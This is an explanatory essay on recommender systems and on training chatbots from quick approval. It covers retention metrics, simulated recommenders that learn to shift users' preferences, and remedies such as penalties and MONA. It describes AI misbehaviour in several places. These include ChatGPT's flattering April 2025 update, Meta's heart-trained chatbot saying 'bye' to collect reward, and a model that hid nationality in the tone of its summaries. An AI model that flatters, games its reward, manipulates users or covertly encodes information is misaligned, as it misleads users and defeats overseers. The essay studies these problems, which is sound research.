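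In the "Digital Addiction" field experiment, people set limits on their own use, which suggests that a metric based on use includes some time they would rather have spent elsewhere. Use also forms habits, so a feed that tempts people to use it more this month would raise their use next month, and the increase would count as a success under a retention metric.

Asking people about the future doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Meta asks users whether they are likely to return, not whether they want to. Somebody who opens the app every night against their own wishes could truthfully answer "very likely", and participants in the "Digital Addiction" experiment did predict their own habits accurately. The ranking system would then show that person more of what keeps them there. A second question, asking whether they would be glad to return, would distinguish these users from those who return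 willingly, but the answers would be less closely linked to retention.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the measured retention is the unwanted kind. The gains in the published tests are fractions of a percent, and none of the papers described here reports asking users whether they regretted their extra visits.

### A definition that counts regret

The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), which convened the working group behind Moehring and colleagues' proposals, defines value differently. KGI's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines the aim as serving people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences" and leaves each platform to decide how. It treats a service as failing if meaningful numbers of users regret their experiences or report losing self-control. By this definition, feed B is worse than feed A.

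KGI also ranks the evidence, giving the most weight to settings that users choose for themselves. If a user hasn't chosen any, the accounts they follow may indicate a lasting preference. Surveys come next, then predictions based on surveys. A platform could also ask small groups of users to deliberate about what the feed should do. Behaviour alone isn't enough, because engaging with an item doesn't show that a person valued it.

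By this standard, YouTube's valued watch time is a reasonable approach because it extends ratings that people gave. Meta's metric also starts from survey answers, but those answers are about expected behaviour. Pinterest's saves are fairly deliberate, but its later signals and Spotify's listening days would need support from something users had said.

KGI's standard has practical weaknesses. Few people use the settings it treats as the best evidence, though Cunningham and colleagues report that the choices of people who use them match surveys and measures of quality well. Regret also shows only harms that people have noticed, so KGI's test addresses the endorsement gap better than the delay gap. The standard would also count following an account as a person's own preference even if X's ranking led them to follow it.

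Moehring and colleagues propose several rules that would help with this. Besides running year-long holdouts, platforms would have to publish the weights in their formulas, their metrics for long-term value and the metrics they use to judge their product teams. They would also have to measure and publish the total harm their recommenders do to groups at particular risk. By default, children would get a feed designed for long-term value, or an unpersonalised feed if the platform knew too little about what was valuable to them.

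These rules depend heavily on how they define value. If retention counts as value, most large platforms could argue that they already comply. A holdout that measures only use has the same limitation. Facebook's experiment ran for two years, twice the proposed minimum, but the published results describe activity and don't show whether either group was better off.

### Why retention may still be a better guide than clicks

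Retention has an advantage over clicks because a misleading headline can attract a click but is less likely to bring the user back. In the two-self model, opening the app is also a more deliberate choice than staying on it. Jonathan Stray, who worked on both the Cunningham review and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that someone who keeps returning to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. He also argues that people spend more of their time on things that matter to them.

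Several results fit this view. Zou and colleagues studied "tolerance", their term for when people continue with a video or product page after realising they don't want it. Ordinary systems log the click as a success. When the researchers changed how a large video platform's model treated such clicks, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%. Workshop participants likewise reported that giving weight to quality often increases long-term retention, and that effortful actions, such as writing a longer comment or bookmarking a post, tend to predict retention better than easy ones. In these cases, pursuing retention would also have wasted less of users' time.

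Retention is also much easier to measure than satisfaction or wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes seldom affect either enough for a typical experiment to detect. A team that judged its work only by wellbeing would usually learn nothing from a test. This is a fair reason to use retention, but not to treat it as equivalent to wellbeing.

The argument for using retention as a proxy is strongest where using a service takes some effort and people can easily go elsewhere, as with a podcast. It is weakest where an app sends notifications, plays the next video automatically and has all of a user's friends on it, because people may then return without having decided to. Platforms could check by asking a random sample of returning users, some months after a change, whether they were glad to have kept using the service. If the gladdest groups also had the highest retention,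 the proxy would be working.

The table compares the methods. Its last column assumes a user who keeps returning and wishes they didn't.

| Method | What it predicts or records | Interval | Longest published test | Effect of a regretted habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valued watch time (YouTube) | A rating of four or five stars | One video | None published | Lowers it only if the user marks down individual videos |
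| Retentive Relevance (Meta) | The user's own expectation of returning; chosen because it predicts next-day use | One day | 14 days | Raises it |
| Saves and revisits (Pinterest, 2025) | A return to a saved Pin | Up to seven days | Two months | Raises it if the habit involves saving |
| Signals from later in the visit (Pinterest, 2026) | Saves, downloads and quickly abandoned Pins | Same day | About a month | Mostly raises it |
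| Surrogate index | Any late outcome found in past data | As long as the past data cover | Varies | Depends on the late outcome chosen |
| Impatient Bandits (Spotify) | Days spent listening to a show | 60 days | Two months | Raises it |
| Long-term user value (KGI) | Preferences that users express, checked against surveys of regret | Not fixed; holdouts of a year or more | None; it is a proposal | Lowers it |

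## Does training for the longer run reduce the harm or reward changing the user?

Platforms that want long-term value mostly forecast one later outcome, such as a return visit, and use that forecast to score each item. Reinforcement learning instead trains a system to choose a series of recommendations for their combined reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe how engineers usually set this up. The state is the platform's record of the user, such as how many political articles they clicked in the past hour and the past day. The action is the item or set of items the system recommends, and it changes the state, because the user responds and the record grows. The reward is a number, usually based on clicks or likes. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Training searches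 for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each state, that maximizes the expected value of:

r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + γ³ × r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the current recommendation, r₁ the reward from the next one, and so on. If γ is 0, only the current recommendation counts, and researchers call the system myopic, or short-sighted. If γ is 0.9, a click ten recommendations from now counts for about a third as much as a click now.

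The sum counts a click the same no matter how the system obtained it. A system can increase the sum by learning what the user likes, or by changing the user's tastes to ones it can satisfy more easily.

### Two videos

Suppose a service can recommend either cookery videos or conspiracy videos to one viewer. The viewer always clicks on half of the cookery videos. At first they click on 30% of the conspiracy videos, but each one the service recommends raises that rate by 10 percentage points, up to 90%. A click is worth 1. The table gives the discounted total for a viewer who never leaves.

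| Discount factor | Always cookery | Always conspiracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 5.00 | 7.22 |

The short-sighted system recommends cookery, which is what the viewer likes now. The far-sighted one recommends conspiracy videos. Compared with recommending cookery, it loses 0.2 of a click on the first recommendation and 0.1 on the second, but gains 0.4 on each one from the seventh onwards. Conspiracy videos become the better choice when γ rises above about 0.69. The system needs no information about persuasion to learn this, only logs in which people who watched a few of these videos went on to click more of them.

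### When a longer view helps

A longer horizon can also reduce harm. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the service less, so counting later clicks in training gives the system an incentive to avoid it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that discouraging clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. Facebook's clickbait experiment, in which activity fell only in the long run, is also consistent with this.

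But a longer horizon makes other kinds of influence possible. A system that plans one step ahead can't learn a method of persuasion that takes five steps. A longer horizon also leaves more time for later rewards to make up for an initial loss. In one of the researchers' examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy content, so showing it to him the first time gives a reward of −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later recommendation of conspiracy content gives 100. The total reward is therefore positive from the third recommendation on.

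Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for simple cases in which a user can move from one set of preferences to another and never back. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the move than it could before, the best policy over a long enough horizon always moves the user. In the two-video example, the average is 0.9 after the move and 0.5 before.

Whether training for the longer run reduces a harm therefore depends on how that harm affects later engagement. Someone who feels cheated uses the service less, so a system trained on long-run engagement loses reward by cheating them. A habit that the user regrets raises the reward. This is also true under the platforms' retention proxies, but a system that plans ahead can find the steps that lead to such a habit.

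### What simulated users showed

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when a recommender manipulates people's opinions to raise long-term engagement. They tested for it with a system that made 30 recommendations in a row to a simulated user, each time choosing between left-wing, centrist and right-wing news sources. They trained the system with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The five simulated users differed in how likely they were to click on each source. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others.

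The system learned to start by gathering information about users, mostly by showing left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and spent the second half of the session on left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. This strategy could increase total clicks because the researchers had assumed that articles from the other side make people more partisan. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article lost about 0.3 of a click, but could raise that user's chance of clicking on later left-wing articles, up to a ceiling of 75%. The system used the same strategy on users it hadn't encountered in training, but not on the centrist, whose tastes it couldn't shift.

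Kasirzadeh and Evans based the assumption on research into exposure to opposing views, but they say their version is greatly simplified. If opposing articles made people more moderate, this strategy would lose clicks. The tampering also gained little over a crude alternative that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The researchers find this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative policy even though a safer one was nearly as good.

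Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how far a recommender moves people's tastes. Their simulated users drifted towards preferences that the users expected the feed to satisfy, an assumption adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences. The researchers also made users with certain tastes more predictable, which gave the system an incentive to push users towards those tastes.

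To judge the results, they asked what the chosen items would have been worth to the same users if their tastes had never changed, and if they had changed under a feed of random items, which stands in for natural change. The table gives the total value over a session.

| System | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
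| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with the same penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users would have found the items worthless before their tastes changed. The short-sighted system moved tastes in the same direction, though less. The researchers say they chose a setting where a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users, and that not every real setting will be like this.

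Keeping a system short-sighted takes more than setting the discount factor γ to 0. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that improve their results by changing the data they will later receive, for instance by driving away users who are hard to predict. The paper calls such an incentive hidden if the training method keeps the system from acting on it.

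Their simplest test was a game in which cooperating loses a player half a point now and gains them one point in the next round. A learner trained only on the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each one still learned only from the current round, but those that happened to cooperate scored better and were kept.

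Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender. They assumed that seeing a topic always increases a user's interest in it, and that people use the service more when it shows them what they like. Population-based training made the system predict clicks more accurately, but it also made users' interests change more and faster, and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only in systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, which suggests that the problem may not show up in less accurate systems.

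A company's procedures could have a similar effect. If engineers train models on immediate clicks but keep whichever one wins a two-month test, they are also selecting for later results, whatever γ they used. This selection is much weaker, because a company compares a few models over months, while the simulation compared 20 every ten steps.

### Has anyone seen this in a real recommender?

None of these studies shows this happening to real users, because all the users were simulated and the researchers specified how recommendations would change them. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still listed work with real human data as future work.

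Companies use reinforcement learning in their products. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to integrate it, and Carroll and colleagues mention work at YouTube, Meta and elsewhere that brought significant gains in performance. A 2023 paper by Cai and colleagues describes using it to raise retention on a very large short-video service. These gains don't show whether such training reduces harm or rewards changing the user. Carroll and colleagues point out that engagement measures don't account for changes in preferences, so a system that completely overwrote somebody's tastes would appear to perform well as long as that person stayed engaged.

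The Spotify system described in the previous section has similarly ambiguous results, although it scores each podcast separately and doesn't plan a sequence of recommendations. More days of listening could mean that it found shows people already wanted, or that it gave them a new taste it could satisfy.

Two experiments described earlier support parts of the theory. X's ranked feed shifted political opinions, and the sleep reminders changed what people watched. But neither experiment shows a system that learned to change people because doing so would increase its reward later.

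Tampering would be difficult to demonstrate in a real recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans define it by comparing a system's policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. Researchers can create that condition in a simulation but not with real people. They could search a real system's logs for the pattern from the simulation, in which the system shows someone unpopular items early and then gains engagement from a different kind. But a good recommender also tries unpopular items early to learn what a new user likes, so the logs might look much the same.

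### Three ways to remove the incentive

The penalty in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 study scores each recommendation by adding up its value under three sets of tastes: the user's current ones, their original ones, and those they would have developed under a random feed. The system still plans ahead but gains less from changing people's tastes. In the simulation, this restored most of what users would have wanted by their original tastes. Engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalized long-horizon system and 8% lower than with the short-sighted one, though the researchers describe the loss as slight.

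The method also depends on a model that predicts how people's tastes will change. The researchers trained one on simulated logs, and it ranked the systems correctly. But it overestimated the combined score of the manipulative, unpenalized long-horizon system, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33.

The weight of the penalty matters too. In the two-video example, suppose the service adds together, with equal weight, the clicks and what each video would have been worth to the viewer with their original tastes. Over ten recommendations, cookery scores 5 + 5 = 10 and conspiracy scores 6.9 + 3 = 9.9, so the penalty is just large enough to favour cookery. Over eleven, conspiracy scores higher, by 11.1 to 11. The service would have to give the original tastes at least twice the weight of clicks to keep cookery ahead over any number of recommendations.

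Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose giving the system no credit for rewards it gains by changing the user's preferences. They call preferences "delicate" because it is hard to say which ones a system should aim for, and easy to do damage by aiming for the wrong ones. Training evaluates each action as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have after some default action. In the example, the conspiracy videos would earn 0.3 of a click each time, however interested the viewer actually became, so ten of them would score 3 against 5 for cookery.

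Under this method, the system has no reason to change the viewer or to prevent a change. A system meant to keep preferences fixed would have a reason to prevent change, even when a good argument would change the viewer's mind. But the method still allows the system to change people by accident, so it is safe only if accidental effects are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that people's political beliefs may be stable in this sense, since most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions. X's feed may be a counterexample if its ranking moved opinions without being trained to do so.

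The calculation is also hard to make because, beyond a single step, even experiments can't in general isolate the part of an effect that passes through the user's preferences, so engineers would need a causal model of the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related objection to a simpler version, which rewards a system for the engagement predicted by a model of the user's earlier tastes. Such a system would keep treating someone as uninterested in politics even if they had developed an interest on their own.

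The third remedy shortens the horizon and asks an overseer to supply the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training maximizes only:

immediate reward + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for later steps. The overseer can be a person or a model that imitates people's judgments. A system trained this way has no incentive to take steps toward a later reward unless the overseer can see why those steps are useful.

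The researchers tested MONA in three settings, none of them a recommender. In one, a language model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it didn't learn to do this, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

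MONA earned less measured reward than ordinary training in this test, as it almost always will. It also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't foresee. It doesn't prevent a system from gaining reward improperly in a single step, so a feed trained this way could still show clickbait if the immediate reward were a click. The researchers don't recommend it for current systems, whose risks they consider limited.

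In a feed, the overseer would also have to estimate whether a video is good for a viewer in the long run, and research on wellbeing gives little basis for doing that one video at a time. Under this method, the overseer can't wait to see what happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, the hints about nationality came back. The overseer could presumably draw on general findings, such as those from a year-long holdout, but not on how this system's recommendation affected this viewer.

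The table applies each objective to ten recommendations in the two-video example.

| What training counts | Cookery | Conspiracy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 5.0 | 6.9 | Pays the system for changing the viewer |
| Clicks, plus value by original tastes | 10.0 | 9.9 | Lost engagement; also discourages welcome changes |
| Clicks, as if tastes had developed without the videos | 5.0 | 3.0 | Needs a causal model of the viewer; allows accidental harm |
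| Next click, plus approval | 0.5 + approval, each time | 0.3 + approval, each time | Only as good as the overseer's foresight |

### Which changes of taste are legitimate?

Suppose the videos were Spanish lessons instead of conspiracy videos. The viewer clicks on 30% of them at first, finds them more rewarding as their Spanish improves, and ends up clicking on 90%. The numbers are the same, but most people would now prefer the far-sighted system. The first two remedies would withhold the lessons, and the third would recommend them only if the overseer approved.

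Carroll and colleagues also conclude from their examples that the mathematical structure of a problem doesn't always determine the right objective. The same mathematics can describe an objectionable influence in one story and a welcome one in another. Somebody therefore has to decide which of the preferences a person holds over time to judge the influence by.

The researchers compared eight ways of deciding and found a flaw in each. Judging each moment by the person's tastes at that moment, as reinforcement learning on clicks in effect does, permits Bob's conversion. Judging everything by the final self is worse because it ignores the person's earlier objections. Judging by the initial self would hold people to their first opinions, including mistaken ones they would have outgrown.

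The initial self can also be wrong about what it wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and remain one, even though he was unhappy.

Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as having no system at all. This rule protects Bob, but it is so strict that doing nothing is often the only policy that passes. In the two-video example, suppose the viewer would watch cookery if there were no system. Measured in clicks, the viewer's original self gets 3 from ten Spanish lessons and 5 from ten cookery videos, so the rule forbids the lessons too.

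Many people who would skip a Spanish lesson tonight would still like to become someone who enjoys them, and clicks don't record that wish. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express preferences about one's own future preferences, and suggest that allowing them could help capture personal autonomy. A service could ask its users for such preferences. If a viewer had said in January that they wanted to learn Spanish, the service would have grounds to keep recommending lessons in February even if they kept skipping them.

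Asking users only after they have changed gives much weaker evidence. Once converted, Bob would say he was glad to have found the videos, and a survey of regret would count him as satisfied. The Spanish learner would say the same. A user's later approval is a good sign if they also wanted the change beforehand, but if they would have refused it, the approval may simply be another effect of the influence.

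Many worthwhile changes fall between these cases, because people can't ask for an interest they have never heard of. A feed that introduced people only to what they had requested would be dull. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without first deciding whether the earlier or later wishes should take priority. But a friend usually has nothing to gain from the change, whereas training rewards a recommender for changes that increase engagement.

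## What does the case show about training AI on quick approval?

Some AI researchers expect people to be able to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, because judging work is usually easier than producing it. Someone who can't solve a crossword clue can often see that the answer fits once they hear it. If most work is like this, people can keep improving a system by rating what it produces, even after it surpasses them.

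Companies already train chatbots partly on quick approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a chatbot's answers, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The argument that judging work is easier than doing it depends on the rater seeing, at the moment of rating, what makes the work good or bad. Suppose a chatbot helps a student with an essay every week. A teacher can tell in ten minutes whether one essay is clear, but can't tell from any of the essays whether a year of such help will leave the student worse at writing alone. Judging that effect is harder than writing any of the essays.

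Recommender systems matter to this debate because they learned from people's quick reactions, on a very large scale, before chatbots did.

### How AI researchers use the example

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the boldest claim. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argues that an algorithm rewarded for clicks does best by changing people's preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. He says people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He then asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

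Russell presents a hypothesis as something that has already happened. The incentive he describes is real in principle, since systems that plan ahead learn to change simulated users when this raises their later reward. But nobody has shown a real recommender learning to do this, and a system that doesn't plan far ahead may get more reward by showing people what they already like. X's ranked feed moved some users' policy views slightly, which is far from the collapse of democracies, and the experiment doesn't show that those users became easier to predict.

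In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano draws a more general distinction between goals that are easy to measure over short periods and goals that aren't. Somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error won't work for helping Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Similarly, it is easier to raise the satisfaction people report than to help them live well.

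Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can search through far more strategies for reaching a measurable goal. He thinks people will cope for a while by noticing problems, choosing better proxies and adding restrictions, but that the system will eventually become too complex for anyone to repair by reasoning about it. People will then have to find repairs by trial and error too, which again means optimizing for something easy to measure.

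Recommenders came up in the comments on the post, though the post itself doesn't mention them. Carl Shulman suggested that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse most of the manipulation caused by Facebook's pursuit of clicks. Christiano was less confident that human ratings would reveal the problem. He imagined overseers rating videos of an AI system's predicted effects, and thought the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. But he also wrote there that his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe.

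Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, also from 2019, applied the idea directly to feeds, pointing out that the most popular recommenders pursue metrics that are easy to measure and improve. Their 2021 paper with Jonathan Stray and other colleagues, *What are you optimizing for?*, describes how platforms usually correct a recommender. Staff notice a bad outcome and give it a name, such as "clickbait". They then collect labelled examples, train a model to recognise more of them, and adjust the ranking to show fewer.

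This process works, but it takes months or years for each problem and begins only when staff notice one. It is therefore more likely to fix problems that affect the staff and people they know. A correction can also cause a new problem that is harder to measure. The researchers give the example of a switch from clicks to time spent, which may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

Stray and his co-authors use the comparison differently from Russell. They borrow ideas from AI safety to improve recommenders, and don't present feeds as a preview of disaster. One of their proposals is to show users a summary of their past month on the service and ask them to reflect on it before rating it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) makes a general connection to other AI, noting that most AI systems optimise some set of metrics and that choosing those metrics well is known to be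 difficult.

### Did the recommenders fail at all?

A sceptic can reply that the recommenders did exactly what the companies rewarded them for, as when Facebook gave points for comments and got comments. On this view, the companies chose a poor but often profitable target, and the example shows nothing about people's ability to judge an AI system's work, because the platforms mostly tracked actions such as clicks and didn't ask people whether the results were good.

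This objection is right about much of the endorsement gap, the difference between what users do and what they approve of. The Twitter users whom Milli and colleagues surveyed could judge the political tweets they were shown, but the ranking didn't use their judgment. The objection is also partly right about harm to third parties, though asking users is a less reliable remedy there because some sincerely want to see the insults.

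The objection is weakest for delayed harm. Users can't report damage they haven't noticed yet, so even a company with good motives and good surveys would miss it. Facebook also had good motives for its 2018 formula, but the formula brought the comments it rewarded without the friendliness the company wanted, which is the kind of failure Christiano describes.

A second reply is that the measured harms to adults' wellbeing are small, and the part researchers can trace to ranking is close to zero over a few months. If recommender systems learned from the quick reactions of billions of people for years and did so little damage, training chatbots on quick reactions might be tolerable too.

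The experimental averages are a good answer to Russell, and to anyone who cites feeds as proof that quick approval leads to catastrophe. They are a weaker answer to the narrower claim that the training signal misses slow effects, because the experiments mostly lasted weeks or months and excluded young teenagers. Missing measurements aren't evidence of harm, though. The endorsement gap is better documented, above all by the field experiment on self-control. Harm to third parties is mostly missing from the averages, because the experiments surveyed the people using the feeds and not the people they posted about.

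The third reply is that people did eventually judge the feeds by their results, even though they couldn't judge the effects one post at a time, since Facebook, YouTube and Instagram all made corrections.

The record supports this, but the judgment came from sources other than the training signal, such as staff research and lawsuits. It was also slow, taking at least four years at Instagram from the first known internal warning. Most of the early corrections dealt with content that a person could recognise as bad on sight, such as angry or misleading posts. Instagram's restrictions for teenagers come closest to correcting a slow harm, but nobody yet knows whether they will succeed.

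Christiano expects people to succeed at first, so successful corrections don't refute him either. But they count against the more fatalistic view that a bad proxy becomes permanent as soon as a company adopts it.

A long delay matters more when the system changes quickly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in its first year. At that rate, a chatbot would get about 20 updates in the four years Instagram took to act. By the time anyone had established that one version caused slow-developing harm, the company would have replaced it, and later versions might or might not have the same fault.

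### ChatGPT learns to flatter

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 is the clearest public case of training on quick approval distorting a chatbot's behavior. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for a model that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, for example by being overly flattering or agreeable.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

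OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, safe and helpful, whether they follow the company's published principles, and whether users like them. As in a feed's scoring formula, the relative weights of the signals shape the result. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

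Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches on the basis of such impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

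This episode offers evidence for both sides of the debate about evaluation. Experienced people who spent time with the model noticed that something was wrong, which supports the idea that people can judge what they couldn't have built. But their judgments were vague, and OpenAI overruled them based on approval ratings that were precise but misleading. The case therefore favours careful human judgment over quick human approval, a distinction that the claim that "judging is easier" tends to miss.

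The case is weaker evidence about delayed harm. OpenAI corrected the fault within days because people could notice it in a single conversation, just as YouTube could see within a single visit that clickbait was failing. A chatbot that became slightly more flattering with each update might never have caused an outcry.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction but didn't say how it would measure that. The measure matters because feed platforms that made similar promises often ended up measuring whether users came back. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, went further in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. He thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

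### Hearts as a training signal

Researchers at Meta trained a model on a similar signal, the heart or "love" reaction that people can add to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that expert raters following a rulebook don't represent ordinary users.

The heart was chosen partly because it predicted retention, defined as still being active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. New users who marked a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies with a heart on their first day had 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for the thumbs-up. An 8% rise in the odds is modest and would raise a 40% retention rate to about 42%.

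The researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already like a chatbot will probably both send more hearts and come back. The link between hearts and retention therefore doesn't show that writing replies that win hearts makes anyone return. Han and colleagues report the effect of their training on hearts, not retention, and note that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model.

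Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers built a set of a million replies, a tenth of which had one, and trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, keeping the weights on safety and expert-rated helpfulness the same and changing only the weight on predicted hearts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from users in a live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
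|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | Up 9.7% | Down 4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | Up 28% | Down 16% | 2.8% |

The rise in "bye" is an example of reward hacking, in which a system earns reward through a feature that usually accompanies good work, without doing better work. People tend to send a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. In one exchange it kept wishing a user well while the user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

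The other side effects are harder to spot. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has turned them down. It was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a pleasant reply may not be a useful one.

Han and colleagues stress that hearts should count only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, and they prefer the moderate version. They write in their summary that training raised hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with the 28% gain lost the most helpfulness.

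The suggested next steps are to train for retention, engagement and trust. A chatbot trained for retention would probably say goodbye less often. It would also be rewarded when users return out of a habit they regret, as a feed is.

### What flattery does after the conversation

The April update and the heart experiment show how training on quick approval changes a chatbot. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied how flattering chatbots affect their users in a paper published in *Science* in 2026. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot felt less responsible for the conflict and were less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

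Users approve of the flattering answers, so asking them whether they liked the conversation wouldn't reveal a problem. The person they quarrelled with loses an apology and has no say in the rating. The user may also lose a friend, but only later. The study measured people's intentions, not what happened to their relationships, so it is good evidence for the first step towards a delayed harm and no evidence about the later steps.

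*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) places this finding in a broader argument. The researchers, most of them at Google, define alignment myopia as a focus on people's immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. They look for such consequences in people's thinking skills, relationships, emotional life, and sense of identity and control.

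In each area, an immediate benefit may come with a later harm. A companion chatbot can relieve loneliness now but make ordinary friendships feel like hard work later. A work assistant saves time, but the worker's skill may fade. In a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise.

There is also evidence of later benefits. Denton and colleagues report that companion chatbots can improve wellbeing for people who already have moderate social networks, that practising a difficult conversation can make the real one easier, and that well-designed tutoring systems improve learning. They describe the risks without estimating their size, and they say that training on approval isn't their only cause. As with the studies in which people quit Facebook, harm from using the product doesn't necessarily come from how the company trained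 it. Experiments that compare a flattering chatbot with a less flattering one come closest to separating the effects of training from the effects of use.

The paper uses recommenders mainly as a warning about half-measures, because most platforms that moved beyond clicks settled for retention. A chatbot company could likewise replace thumbs-up ratings with return visits and call the result long-term satisfaction.

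### Asking later

Training can't wait a year for people to see the consequences of a chatbot's advice before they rate it. In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed a faster method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A model simulates what might happen if the user followed the advice, and the rater sees that outcome before judging the advice.

If a shopping assistant told a customer that a television had a feature it lacks, the customer would rate the answer highly at first, but poorly after seeing a simulated evening of looking for the missing feature. In tests covering shopping, restaurant and course advice, training on ratings given after such simulations served users' real goals better than training on immediate ratings.

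Training on simulated outcomes suits mistakes whose consequences soon become clear. Researchers don't know what a year of flattery does to somebody's friendships, so a simulation of it would be only a guess. MONA, another training method, has the same limit because it relies on an overseer's foresight.

When OpenAI launched Sora, an app with a feed of AI-generated videos, in September 2025, it made an unusually specific promise to judge the app by users' hindsight. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel that their lives were better for using it. If they didn't, the company would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would discontinue the service. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

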